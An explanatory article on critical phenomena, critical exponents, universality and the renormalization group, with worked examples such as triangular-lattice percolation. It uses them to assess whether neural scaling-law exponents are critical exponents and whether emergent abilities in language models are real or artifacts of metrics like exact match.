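# Critical phenomena and critical exponents as lenses on neural scaling and the onset of abilities

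## What are critical points, critical exponents and universality?

Critical phenomena are the behaviour of matter close to a critical point, the temperature or pressure at which the difference between two phases vanishes. Water has one at a pressure of 218 atmospheres, where liquid and steam become the same fluid. A magnet has one at the temperature where its magnetism disappears. Near such a point, many measurable quantities follow power laws, and the exponents are the same in substances that otherwise have little in common. Physicists took about a century to explain this, from van der Waals's theory of fluids in 1873 to Kenneth Wilson's renormalization group in 1971. Researchers have since applied the theory to neural networks, whose error falls as a power law with size and whose abilities sometimes seem to appear abruptly. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), for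 example, Chen, Wang and colleagues compute critical exponents for a network's delayed move from memorizing to generalizing. Judging such claims requires understanding the original physics.

### Phase transitions in a magnet

In a uniaxial magnet, every atom carries a small magnetic moment, called a spin, that can point only up or down along one axis of the crystal. The standard model of such a magnet is the Ising model, in which each spin interacts only with its neighbours. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, but heat scrambles them. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies to drive the system through a transition. The net magnetization per spin, m, is the order parameter, a measured quantity that distinguishes the two phases. With no external magnetic field, m is zero above a temperature T_c and nonzero below it.

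The theory also requires the correlation length, ξ, the distance over which fluctuations are related to one another. Far above T_c, an upward spin biases only the spins close by. The bias reaches further as the magnet cools, and at T_c the correlation length becomes infinite, as Wilson explained in his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982). The same thing happens in water. Near the critical point, bubbles of steam and drops of liquid mix at every size down to the atomic, and the fluid turns milky because those about a micron across scatter light strongly.

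*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) uses the magnet to distinguish two types of phase transition. If the magnet is held below T_c while an outside field is swept from up to down, m jumps from a positive value to the equal negative one as the field passes through zero. A jump in the order parameter marks a first-order transition. The jump shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at T_c. If the magnet is instead cooled through T_c with no field, m leaves zero without a jump but with a sharp bend, a mathematical singularity, and the transition is continuous. The critical point is the value of the control parameter at which a continuous transition occurs and the correlation length diverges.

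A crossover, by contrast, stays smooth however large the system becomes. Liquid water can become vapour this way, without a phase transition, if its pressure and temperature follow a path around the critical point. Steepness does not reliably distinguish a crossover from a transition. Non-interacting spins, for example, have an average magnetization of tanh h, where h is the field in units of the temperature. In a very cold sample, the magnetization rises from nearly −1 to nearly +1 within a tiny change of field, which looks like a jump, but adding more spins does not make the rise any steeper.

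### Exponents, and the puzzle of universality

Write t = (T − T_c)/T_c for the distance from the critical point. A critical exponent is the power with which a quantity vanishes or diverges as t goes to zero. Three of them matter most:

m ∝ (−t)^β, for the magnetization just below T_c

χ ∝ |t|^(−γ), for the susceptibility χ, the response of m to a weak field

ξ ∝ |t|^(−ν), for the correlation length

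The older account of these laws, mean-field theory, replaces the fluctuating neighbours of each spin by their average. In Lev Landau's 1937 version, the free energy (the quantity minimized in equilibrium) has the form r m² + u m⁴ near T_c, where r is proportional to t and u is a positive constant. When t is positive, the minimum is at m = 0. When t is negative, setting the derivative 2rm + 4um³ to zero gives minima at m² = −r/(2u), so m grows as (−t)^(1/2). The theory therefore predicts β = 1/2 for every magnet and every fluid.

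Landau correctly predicted that very different systems share an exponent, but he got its value wrong. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) recounts that E. A. Guggenheim fitted the densities of seven fluids in 1945 and found β close to 1/3. Lars Onsager had already solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly, and his solution gives ν = 1, whereas mean-field theory gives 1/2.

The best current values for three dimensions come from the conformal bootstrap, which uses consistency conditions on scale-invariant theories to narrow down the exponents. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) used it in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* to obtain ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612, where η describes how correlations fall off with distance at the critical point. The other two exponents follow from the standard relations β = ν(1 + η)/2 and γ = ν(2 − η).

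| | β | γ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ising model, two dimensions (exact) | 1/8 | 7/4 | 1 |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.3264 | 1.2371 | 0.6300 |

The exponents in the three-dimensional row apply both to uniaxial magnets and to water at its critical point, so β is about 0.326 for both. This is puzzling because water molecules and atomic spins interact through quite different forces. There is little room to doubt these values. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues, 2026) compares about two dozen estimates from simulation, series expansion and several other methods, and every value of ν lies between 0.628 and 0.631.

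Simulations can also test universality directly. Qian, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Ising models on the hydrogen peroxide and other lattices*, simulated six three-dimensional Ising models in which each spin interacts with as few as three neighbours or as many as 32. The critical temperature depends heavily on such details: in units of the coupling between spins it is about 1.74 on the three-neighbour lattice and about 4.51 on the ordinary cubic one. The exponents agreed across all six. A joint fit gives ν of about 0.6301 and β of about 0.3265. (The fit's ν differs from the bootstrap value by less than one part in a thousand, but that is still some five times its stated error, so the error bar probably leaves something out.)

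### Blocks, rescaling and fixed points

Leo Kadanoff proposed the central idea for an explanation in 1966, and Wilson turned it into a method of calculation called the renormalization group. Each round of the method goes as follows.

1. Average. Divide the lattice into blocks, say of 2 × 2 × 2 spins, and replace each block by a single spin that points the way most of its members do.
2. Rescale. The new lattice has a spacing b times the old one (here b = 2), so shrink it by b to recover the original spacing. Counted in lattice spacings, the correlation length has fallen by the factor b.
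3. Find the temperature and field at which the new spins reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old. Near the critical point the change is a multiplication: t′ = b^(y_t) t and h′ = b^(y_h) h.

The exponents follow from the two numbers y_t and y_h. Since ξ must fall by a factor of b while t grows by a factor of b^(y_t), the law ξ ∝ |t|^(−ν) requires ν = 1/y_t. In d dimensions, a similar argument gives β = (d − y_h)/y_t. Because two numbers determine all three exponents, β, γ and ν cannot vary independently, and below four dimensions they satisfy γ = dν − 2β. The values in the table agree with this, since 3 × 0.6300 − 2 × 0.3264 ≈ 1.237.

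Block spins do not interact in quite the same simple way as the original spins, although Kadanoff had assumed they did. Averaging generates new couplings, between more distant spins or among four spins at a time. Kadanoff credits Wilson with keeping all of these in the calculation and repeating the procedure indefinitely. The couplings change with each repetition, which physicists call flow. At a fixed point they stop changing. The correlation length ξ must then equal ξ/b, so it is either zero or infinite. A fixed point with infinite ξ describes a critical point.

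If a system starts slightly off the fixed point, each round multiplies the deviation by b^y, where y depends on the type of deviation. A deviation is called relevant if y is positive, so that it grows, irrelevant if y is negative, so that it shrinks, and marginal in the rare case that y = 0. Temperature and field are relevant for the magnet, which is why an experimenter has to tune both to reach the critical point. The shape of the lattice, the number of interacting neighbours, and the difference between a spin and a water molecule are all irrelevant. Systems that differ only in irrelevant ways flow to the same fixed point and so have the same exponents. They form a universality class, which is determined mainly by the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter.

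Irrelevant deviations can still be large enough to matter after blocking. Qian and colleagues put the exponent of the slowest-shrinking deviation in the three-dimensional Ising class at y = −0.821, so about 15 per cent of that deviation remains after blocking has enlarged the scale tenfold.

Mean-field theory fails because it leaves out fluctuations at scales between the atom and the correlation length. Wilson shows that these fluctuations stop mattering above four dimensions, where Landau's exponents are correct. Even a deliberately crude version of his calculation, valid just below four dimensions but extended to three, gives ν as 0.6 rather than the mean-field value of 1/2.

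### An example in full: percolation

The averaging step is hard for most models, but for percolation an approximate version can be written in one line. Each site of a lattice is filled at random with probability p and is otherwise empty. Neighbouring filled sites form clusters. When p is small, all clusters are small, and above a threshold p_c one of them spans the lattice. The control parameter is p, the order parameter is the fraction of sites in the spanning cluster, and ξ is the typical width of the clusters that remain finite. The theory applies even though percolation has no temperature or energy.

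On a triangular lattice, we can group the sites into triangles of three and replace each triangle with one site, which counts as filled if at least two of the three were. Several texts work through this case, including *Scaling Properties, Fractals, and the Renormalisation Group Approach to Percolation*.

 All three sites are filled with probability p³. Exactly two are filled with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three can be the empty one. The new lattice therefore has the filling probability

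p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At a fixed point p′ = p, so p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, which has roots 0, 1/2 and 1. The roots 0 and 1 are the empty and full lattices. Applying the formula repeatedly from p = 0.55 gives 0.575, 0.611, 0.664, 0.737 and so on, approaching 1. From p = 0.45, the values fall symmetrically toward 0. Between 0 and 1, only p = 1/2 stays unchanged, so it is the critical point.

The slope of p′ against p is 6p(1 − p), which equals 3/2 at p = 1/2. A small deviation from 1/2 thus grows by a factor of 3/2 per round, and is relevant. The length factor comes from geometry. One new site stands for three old ones and covers three times the area, so the spacing has grown by √3. The correlation length, counted in lattice spacings, falls by √3 in the same round, and ξ ∝ |p − 1/2|^(−ν) then requires (3/2)^ν = √3. Taking logarithms,

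ν = ln √3 / ln(3/2) ≈ 1.355

The exact value is 4/3, so the estimate is 1.6 per cent too high. This is remarkably good for a block of three sites, but it is partly luck. Percolation depends on connections, as *Scaling Properties, Fractals, and the Renormalisation Group Approach to Percolation* (2007) stresses, and a majority vote does not track them. Two neighbouring triangles can both count as filled even though their filled sites do not touch. The exact match at p = 1/2 does not carry over to other lattices or blocks. For percolation along the bonds of a square lattice, *Percolation, Renormalization and the Quantum-Hall Transition* gets ν = 1.4274 from a small block, which is about 7 per cent too high. The true exponent is 4/3 on both lattices, but the threshold is not universal. For sites on the square lattice, it is roughly 0.593 rather than 1/2.

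### Finite-size scaling and data collapse

Every real sample is finite, and a finite system has no true phase transition. The properties of a magnet follow from a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of its spins. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, and so does any finite sum of them, so a singularity can appear only in the limit of infinitely many spins. Physicists were slow to agree on this. At a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam, the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote, and according to a story Kadanoff repeats, the room split evenly.

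What a finite system does have is a rounded version of the transition, and the rounding obeys a law of its own. In a sample of side L, correlations cannot extend beyond L. The sample behaves like an infinite one until ξ has grown to about L, which happens when |t| is about L^(−1/ν). The transition therefore narrows as L^(−1/ν). Making the sample ten times wider narrows it by a factor of about 39 in the three-dimensional Ising model, and by 5.6 in two-dimensional percolation. Putting the same value of |t| into m ∝ (−t)^β shows that m at the critical point shrinks as L^(−β/ν). Finite-size scaling joins the two statements in one formula:

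m = L^(−β/ν) F(t L^(1/ν))

The function F is the same for every size. Well below T_c, where L is much larger than ξ, F(x) must grow as |x|^β so that the powers of L cancel, leaving the law for the infinite magnet.

To test the formula, researchers measure m against temperature at several system sizes. Larger systems give steeper curves, but if m L^(β/ν) is plotted against t L^(1/ν) with the right T_c, β and ν, all the curves fall on the single curve F. This is called data collapse. In practice, researchers search for the three values that make the curves overlap most closely.

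Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic phase transitions in lattice spin systems with severe kinetic constraints*, did this for a square lattice on which crowded sites freeze permanently. They tracked the largest connected region of unfrozen sites as the initial density rose, on lattices up to 32,000 sites wide. Frozen sites form clumps, unlike the independent sites of ordinary percolation, so the exponents could have differed. The collapse gave ν = 1.3375 ± 0.0027 and β = 0.1395 ± 0.0016, compared with exact percolation values of 4/3 (1.3333) and 5/36 (0.1389).

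One can also locate the critical point without knowing any exponents. Qian and colleagues use the ratio Q = ⟨m²⟩²/⟨m⁴⟩, where the brackets denote averages over many configurations. The factors of L^(−β/ν) cancel, so Q depends only on t L^(1/ν), and curves of Q against t for different sizes cross at t = 0, apart from small corrections. The closely related Binder cumulant serves the same purpose.

System size also distinguishes the other types of change. Below T_c, the spins of a small magnet flip almost together when the field reverses, and the width of this first-order jump is inversely proportional to the number of spins, so it scales as L^(−d). The non-interacting spins follow the same tanh h curve at every L, so their change does not narrow and has no exponent to measure.

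Collapse on small systems can mislead, though. *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* is a recent case in point:

 the 2026 paper reports a collapse with ν of about 0.57 and β/ν of about 0.49, where the accepted values are 0.630 and 0.518. Its lattices were too small for the irrelevant deviations to have died away, and the analysis held T_c fixed although the apparent transition temperature shifts with L. The remedy it proposes is lattices of at least 32 spins a side, better statistics, and a fit that includes the leading correction to scaling. Qian's group went up to 256.

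## Are the exponents of neural scaling laws critical exponents?

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss E measures how badly it does so. E is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A neural scaling law is an empirical power law relating this loss to the network's size, training data, training time or compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). For size, it usually has the form

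E = E0 + c N^(−a)

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and a is the scaling exponent. E0 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network becomes, because text is never fully predictable.

### How well the exponents are known

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as N^(−0.076) when size was the bottleneck, and as P^(−0.095) when the number of training tokens, P, was. With compute it fell as the power −0.050. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and used the results to design a larger one, Chinchilla, which gave their law its usual name. They added a term for size to a term for data:

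E = 1.69 + 406 N^(−0.34) + 411 P^(−0.28)

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit changed the data exponent to 0.37.

| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent | E0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0 (assumed) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 |
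| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 1.82 ± 0.03 |

Much of the gap between the first row and the others may come from E0. On a logarithmic plot, the slope of the total loss equals *a* times (E − E0)/E. If only a quarter of the loss is reducible, someone who assumes E0 is zero will measure an exponent of 0.34 as 0.085. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, suggest that this explains the early value of 0.095.

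The choice of formula also matters. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive law with one that couples N and P, using losses from a newer family of models called Farseer. The coupled law has about a third of the additive law's error when extrapolated to larger models. The data exponent here changed by almost a third on a single set of training runs, whereas physicists agree on ν for the three-dimensional Ising model to within a fraction of a per cent.

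### The missing critical point

A critical exponent describes what happens as a control parameter approaches one particular value, whereas in a scaling law N just keeps growing. Kaplan and colleagues write E = (N_c/N)^0.076 with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³, where N_c is the value of N at which the fitted loss equals 1. They note that this constant depends on the vocabulary and has no fundamental meaning, so it is not a counterpart of T_c, though the notation can make it look like one. The exponents that Chen and colleagues compute for grokking are at least of the right type, since they describe behavior as a function of distance from a critical temperature.

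The closest physical counterpart of a neural scaling law is the way magnetization depends on system size exactly at the critical point. It falls as L^(−β/ν), where L is the system's side length, or as L^(−0.518) in the three-dimensional Ising model. But a power law in size is weak evidence of criticality, because averaging independent spins also produces one. Far above T_c the spins are nearly independent, so the typical net magnetization per spin is about one over the square root of their number, which in three dimensions is proportional to L^(−3/2).

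The exponent 0.518 holds only at T_c. Slightly above T_c, the curve eventually steepens to L^(−3/2), and slightly below it, the curve levels off at a nonzero magnetization. To show that a network is critical in this sense, one would need to find a similar control parameter and show that the law N^(−a) breaks down above and below some value of it. The experiments behind the table did not test for such a parameter.

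### How data can set the exponent

If there is no critical point, the power law must have another source, and the data are an obvious candidate. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) starts from a very wide network, whose outputs follow a Gaussian process, meaning that they have a joint bell-curve distribution at any set of inputs. Such a network's output is a sum of independent patterns called modes, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, ..., like the harmonics of a string. Each mode has a strength s_k, which measures how readily the network produces it. The exponent follows in four steps.

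1. Suppose that the strengths fall as k^(−1−u), and that the squared weights of the modes in the target function fall as k^(−1−v). Many real datasets have roughly this form.
2. After training on P examples, the network reproduces a fraction s_k/(s_k + w/P) of mode k, where w is a constant set by the noise in training. The fraction is close to 1 if P s_k is much larger than w, and close to 0 if it is much smaller.
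3. The boundary lies where s_k = w/P. The network has therefore learned the modes up to a number k_P that grows as P^(1/(1+u)).
4. The error is the squared weight of the modes still missing. Summing k^(−1−v) from k_P upward gives something proportional to k_P^(−v), so the error falls as P^(−v/(1+u)).

With u = v = 1, four times the data doubles the number of learned modes and halves the error. Random fluctuations in the trained network add a second error term, which falls as P^(−u/(1+u)). The two terms have the same exponent when u = v, but if u is smaller than v, the second falls more slowly and eventually dominates.

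The exponent here depends on u and v, so it can take a continuous range of values. It also holds only over the range where the data follow a power law. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) found that, in a related model, the loss stops improving once the data's spectrum of modes runs out.

### What the renormalization group adds

Real networks have finite width, which makes the modes interact. Peraza Coppola and colleagues handle this with a renormalization group. They remove the weakest modes a thin slice at a time, correct the remaining theory for each removal, and rescale k. The interaction grows under this procedure, so it is a relevant perturbation. But the procedure stops at k_P, and more data leaves fewer unlearned modes to remove, so the interaction grows less. At large P, networks that started out different approach the same Gaussian process,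 which acts as the fixed point. In a numerical example with u = 0.2 and v = 0.3, the error curves with and without the interaction start with different slopes and later approach the same exponent.

This is a form of universality, but it differs from the magnet's. In a magnet, each type of deviation grows or shrinks with a single exponent y. In the network, the interaction connects every mode to every other, and different contributions grow at different rates, so a range of exponents replaces the single y. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this range a scaling interval. Their equations also lack a conventional Wilson–Fisher fixed point, the type that gives the three-dimensional Ising model its unusual exponents. At a Gaussian fixed point, the exponents come from counting powers, in this case those of the data.

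The ratio P/w appears in their equations where the distance t from the critical point appears in Landau's, and k_P can be read as the counterpart of 1/ξ. The exponent 1/(1+u) then corresponds to ν, and u = 1 gives the mean-field value of 1/2. On this reading, though, the critical point is at P = 0, and adding data moves the network away from it.

The theory is also limited to weakly nonlinear networks. The paper acknowledges that machine learning has no canonical notion of scale, or of how to average out small-scale detail. In a magnet, the lattice determines both, whereas the theory's ordering of modes by strength is a choice.

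### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take nearly the opposite view. They propose that present-day language models share one set of exponents, and that the details of their data or architecture affect only the coefficients. In their formula, the reducible loss is a sum of three terms, which fall as time^(−1/3), 1/width and 1/depth. Width is the number of dimensions in which the network represents each token, and depth is its number of layers.

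The time term has the most complete derivation, by Liu and colleagues. A language model's last step, softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. These scores must be large for the model to predict one token confidently. Let g be their typical size. Predictions remain uncertain on inputs where the two highest scores nearly tie, and the share of such inputs falls as 1/g, so the loss does too. The slope of the loss with respect to g falls as 1/g². Training follows this slope, so g grows at a rate proportional to 1/g², which makes g³ proportional to time. The loss therefore falls as time^(−1/3), and the derivation doesn't require a power law in the data.

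For width, the explanation is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The mean squared overlap of random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, which gives the loss its 1/width term. For depth, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) presents evidence that most layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, although it does not rule out other mechanisms. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) looks to attention, the operation by which tokens draw information from one another, to explain why the layers behave alike.

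Liu and Gore combine the terms into a scaling law for compute. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth. At the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, so N grows as the cube of either and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). If training is a single pass through the data, time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, P, so the loss also falls as P^(−1/3). Compute is about 6NP, and the best split increases N and P in equal proportion. The reducible loss then falls as compute^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the compute, with a model eight times as large and eight times as much data.

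The evidence is strongest for the time exponent. Liu and Gore left it free for four models from Pythia, a family with published snapshots from throughout training, and obtained values from 0.31 to 0.37, measuring time as the sum of the step sizes taken in training. The evidence for width and depth is thinner. For Pythia, they fitted three constants to only six models, and they call the result less conclusive. The Chinchilla data cover more combinations of width and depth, and agree with the formula once runs with too little training are excluded. The Farseer models also agree, but their width is strictly proportional to their depth, so they can be used to test only the combined N^(−1/3). Most of these fits set the exponents in advance, so a good fit shows only that the data are consistent with those values.

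Even if the exponent of 1/3 is right, it differs from a critical exponent in where it applies. Liu and colleagues derive it for an intermediate period, when g is large but still far below the value that the target requires. In their simple model, the power law gives way to exponential convergence as the network gets close to its target, whereas a critical power law becomes more accurate as the system nears the critical point.

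### A rival prediction from language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, also predict an exponent without fitting it to the loss, but get a different value. They measured two properties of TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−0.88), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(−0.325). With P training tokens, sampling noise is about P^(−1/2), so the model can detect correlations only up to the distance where n^(−0.88) is about P^(−1/2). That distance grows as P^0.57, and substituting it for n in the uncertainty law gives a loss that falls as P^(−0.185). For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the same calculation gives P^(−0.141).

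Transformers trained from scratch on both collections agreed with the predictions. The stated errors are 0.013 and 0.025, so both exponents are well below 1/3. But they differ by only about 1.6 times their combined error, which does not yet show that the exponent varies between text collections.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) provides better evidence that exponents vary, showing that they shift steadily as the training language is simplified. But it also reports scaling laws for random walks on graphs, where the data contain no explicit power law, so scaling does not require one. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) offers a rival account based on data for scaling with width too, deriving a law that depends on how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones.

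Both camps borrow the term "universality class", but they use it differently. Cagnetta and colleagues mean a set of architectures that share an exponent on any given dataset, though that exponent may differ between datasets. Liu and Gore expect the exponent to stay the same across a wide range of data as well, which is closer to the term's meaning in physics.

Liu and Gore suggest that the two predictions apply to different stages of training. Early on, the model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. This is plausible, and Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that their tests reach only a few tens of tokens of context. But the two groups may also be measuring different things. Cagnetta's group limited the supply of text and ensured that compute was not the bottleneck, whereas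 the softmax argument concerns the number of training steps. Training repeatedly on the same text could distinguish the two accounts. Liu and Gore expect extra steps to keep reducing the loss, provided the text is varied enough, while Cagnetta's group expects the amount of distinct text to set a limit that repetition cannot remove.

### A critical point in the data?

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposes a way that true critical exponents could enter neural scaling laws. He treats possible inputs as sites on a high-dimensional lattice and joins two neighbours if the same rule predicts both. Each cluster of joined sites is a separate subtask, and the fraction p of neighbouring pairs that are joined is a control parameter, as in percolation. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−τ), where τ is a critical exponent equal to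 5/2 in six or more dimensions.

From this Brill infers that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2). A sample of P examples covers the clusters that hold more than about 1/P of the data, which are roughly the √P largest. If the model easily learns each subtask once it has seen it, the remaining clusters contribute a total error proportional to P^(−1/2). Brill compares this exponent of 0.5 with the measured 0.28 and 0.37, and concludes that language models could still learn more efficiently from data.

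The step from sizes to ranks is doubtful. Brill ranks clusters by the chance that a random site belongs to a cluster of size s or larger, which falls as s^(−1/2). This counts each cluster once for every site in it. Counting each cluster only once gives s^(−3/2), so the size of the k-th largest cluster falls as k^(−2/3), too slowly for the argument to yield P^(−1/2). Brill's simulations agree with his formula, but they grow each cluster from a random starting site, which introduces the same bias toward large clusters. They also use nearest-neighbour regression rather than a neural network.

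The model supplies a control parameter, p, that other accounts lack. Below the threshold, the power law in cluster size has a cutoff, and above it, one giant cluster dominates. But p is a free parameter, and nothing in the theory drives it to the threshold. Brill suggests that people select datasets near the threshold because data far below it look random and data far above it are too hard to learn. One could test this by looking for such clusters in real text, but Brill leaves that to future work.

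### Collapse and power laws without criticality

Data collapse is a standard test for critical scaling in physics, and the loss curves of neural networks can also collapse. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and chess games, giving each model the amount of data that made best use of its compute. When they subtracted E0 from each loss curve and divided both the loss and the compute by their final values, the curves for different model sizes coincided. If the step size shrank to zero over training, the curves differed by less than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

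A short calculation explains the collapse without any critical point. Suppose that the reducible loss is P^(−a) + N^(−a′). Minimizing it at fixed compute keeps the first term at a′/a times the second, whatever the size of the model. Call this ratio r. At a fraction x of the way through training, the loss divided by its final value is

(r x^(−a) + 1)/(r + 1)

in which N no longer appears. The collapse is still a sensitive check on how a team scales its models. In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues let the training data grow as N^1.2 instead of the optimal N^1.02, and the curves separated. But any sum of two power laws passes this test, wherever the power laws come from.

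Neuroscience has already had a dispute over whether power laws of this kind imply criticality. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, recorded more than a thousand cells in the mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. They merged the most correlated pairs of cells, then the most correlated pairs of pairs, and so on, imitating Kadanoff's blocks. Several quantities followed power laws in the size of the merged group. In a longer account, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), they suggested that a renormalization-group fixed point underlies this scaling. They had tested whether place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, could explain it more simply, but simulated place cells that fired independently of one another did not reproduce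 the scaling.

*Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity* (Briguglio, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with mice running along a 40-metre virtual track. On a track that long, some cells fire in many places and others in few. Simulated cells that varied in the same way reproduced the measured exponents, though they still did not interact. The exponents also changed when the analysis used fewer cells or a shorter stretch of track, which should not happen in a scale-invariant system. The power laws came from pooling independent units with a wide range of scales. Similarly, the scaling law in the calculation of Peraza Coppola and colleagues comes from summing independent modes of widely different strength.

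## Do abilities appear suddenly in the model, or only in the metric?

A language model's loss averages over many predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if particular abilities improve in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed dozens of tasks on which models seemed to improve abruptly with scale. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a plot of performance against scale, the score stays close to chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

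Wei and colleagues called this a phase transition, meaning "a dramatic change in overall behavior" that nobody would have foreseen by studying smaller systems. This definition concerns what observers can predict. It doesn't require a diverging correlation length, so a steep crossover could satisfy it as well as a true transition.

One of their curves shows combined scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Its score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not rise until 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Another curve shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. Models with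 about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the metric contributed to the apparent suddenness. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a shared collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abrupt improvements also appeared on classification tasks, which don't have long answers that a model could get partly right.

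### The argument from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability q, and that the answer is K tokens long. Exact match, a metric that gives credit only for a completely correct answer, will then be about q^K. (The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true.) For an answer of ten tokens:

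| q | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but exact match stays near zero after the first increase and reaches about a third after the second. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast because they miss rare successes. A model with q = 0.5 scores zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

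The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so errors don't compound across tokens. But the model gets credit only if the right option has the highest probability, so that probability can rise gradually for a long time without improving the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change, add or delete to correct an answer, and the curves became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, and their accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as q^K implies.

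They next examined BIG-Bench, where only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent abilities in a hand-annotated list. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, not just with those two metrics. When they replaced LaMDA's multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

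Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in vision networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. In small networks trained to compress and reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. Transformers trained to classify handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the score required every character in a short sequence to be right.

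These tests show convincingly that a metric can create a jump. They are weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth, because they cover only four models, with wide gaps in size. The two largest GPT-3 versions tested differ in size by a factor of 26, so the tests could easily miss a step between them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may still have emergent abilities, and they limit their claim to some of the reported ones.

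### How steep a rise can compounding produce?

The following calculation is not from Schaeffer and colleagues, though it starts from their formula. Suppose that the loss per token on a task falls to zero as a power law, E = (c/N)^a, where c is a constant. Since E = −ln q, exact match is

q^K = exp(−KE) = exp(−(N\*/N)^a), with N\* = c K^(1/a)

Answer length affects the score only through N\*, the model size at which the score reaches 37 per cent. If a = 1/3, answers ten times as long need a model 1,000 times as large to reach the same score. On a logarithmic axis for N, longer answers shift the curve to the right without changing its shape, whereas a phase transition would get sharper as the system grew.

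The curve narrows as the number of tokens grows when it is plotted against q. The score goes from 10 to 90 per cent between q = 0.79 and 0.99 for ten tokens, and between 0.977 and 0.999 for a hundred. But raising q by the last few hundredths takes so many extra parameters that it cancels the narrowing.

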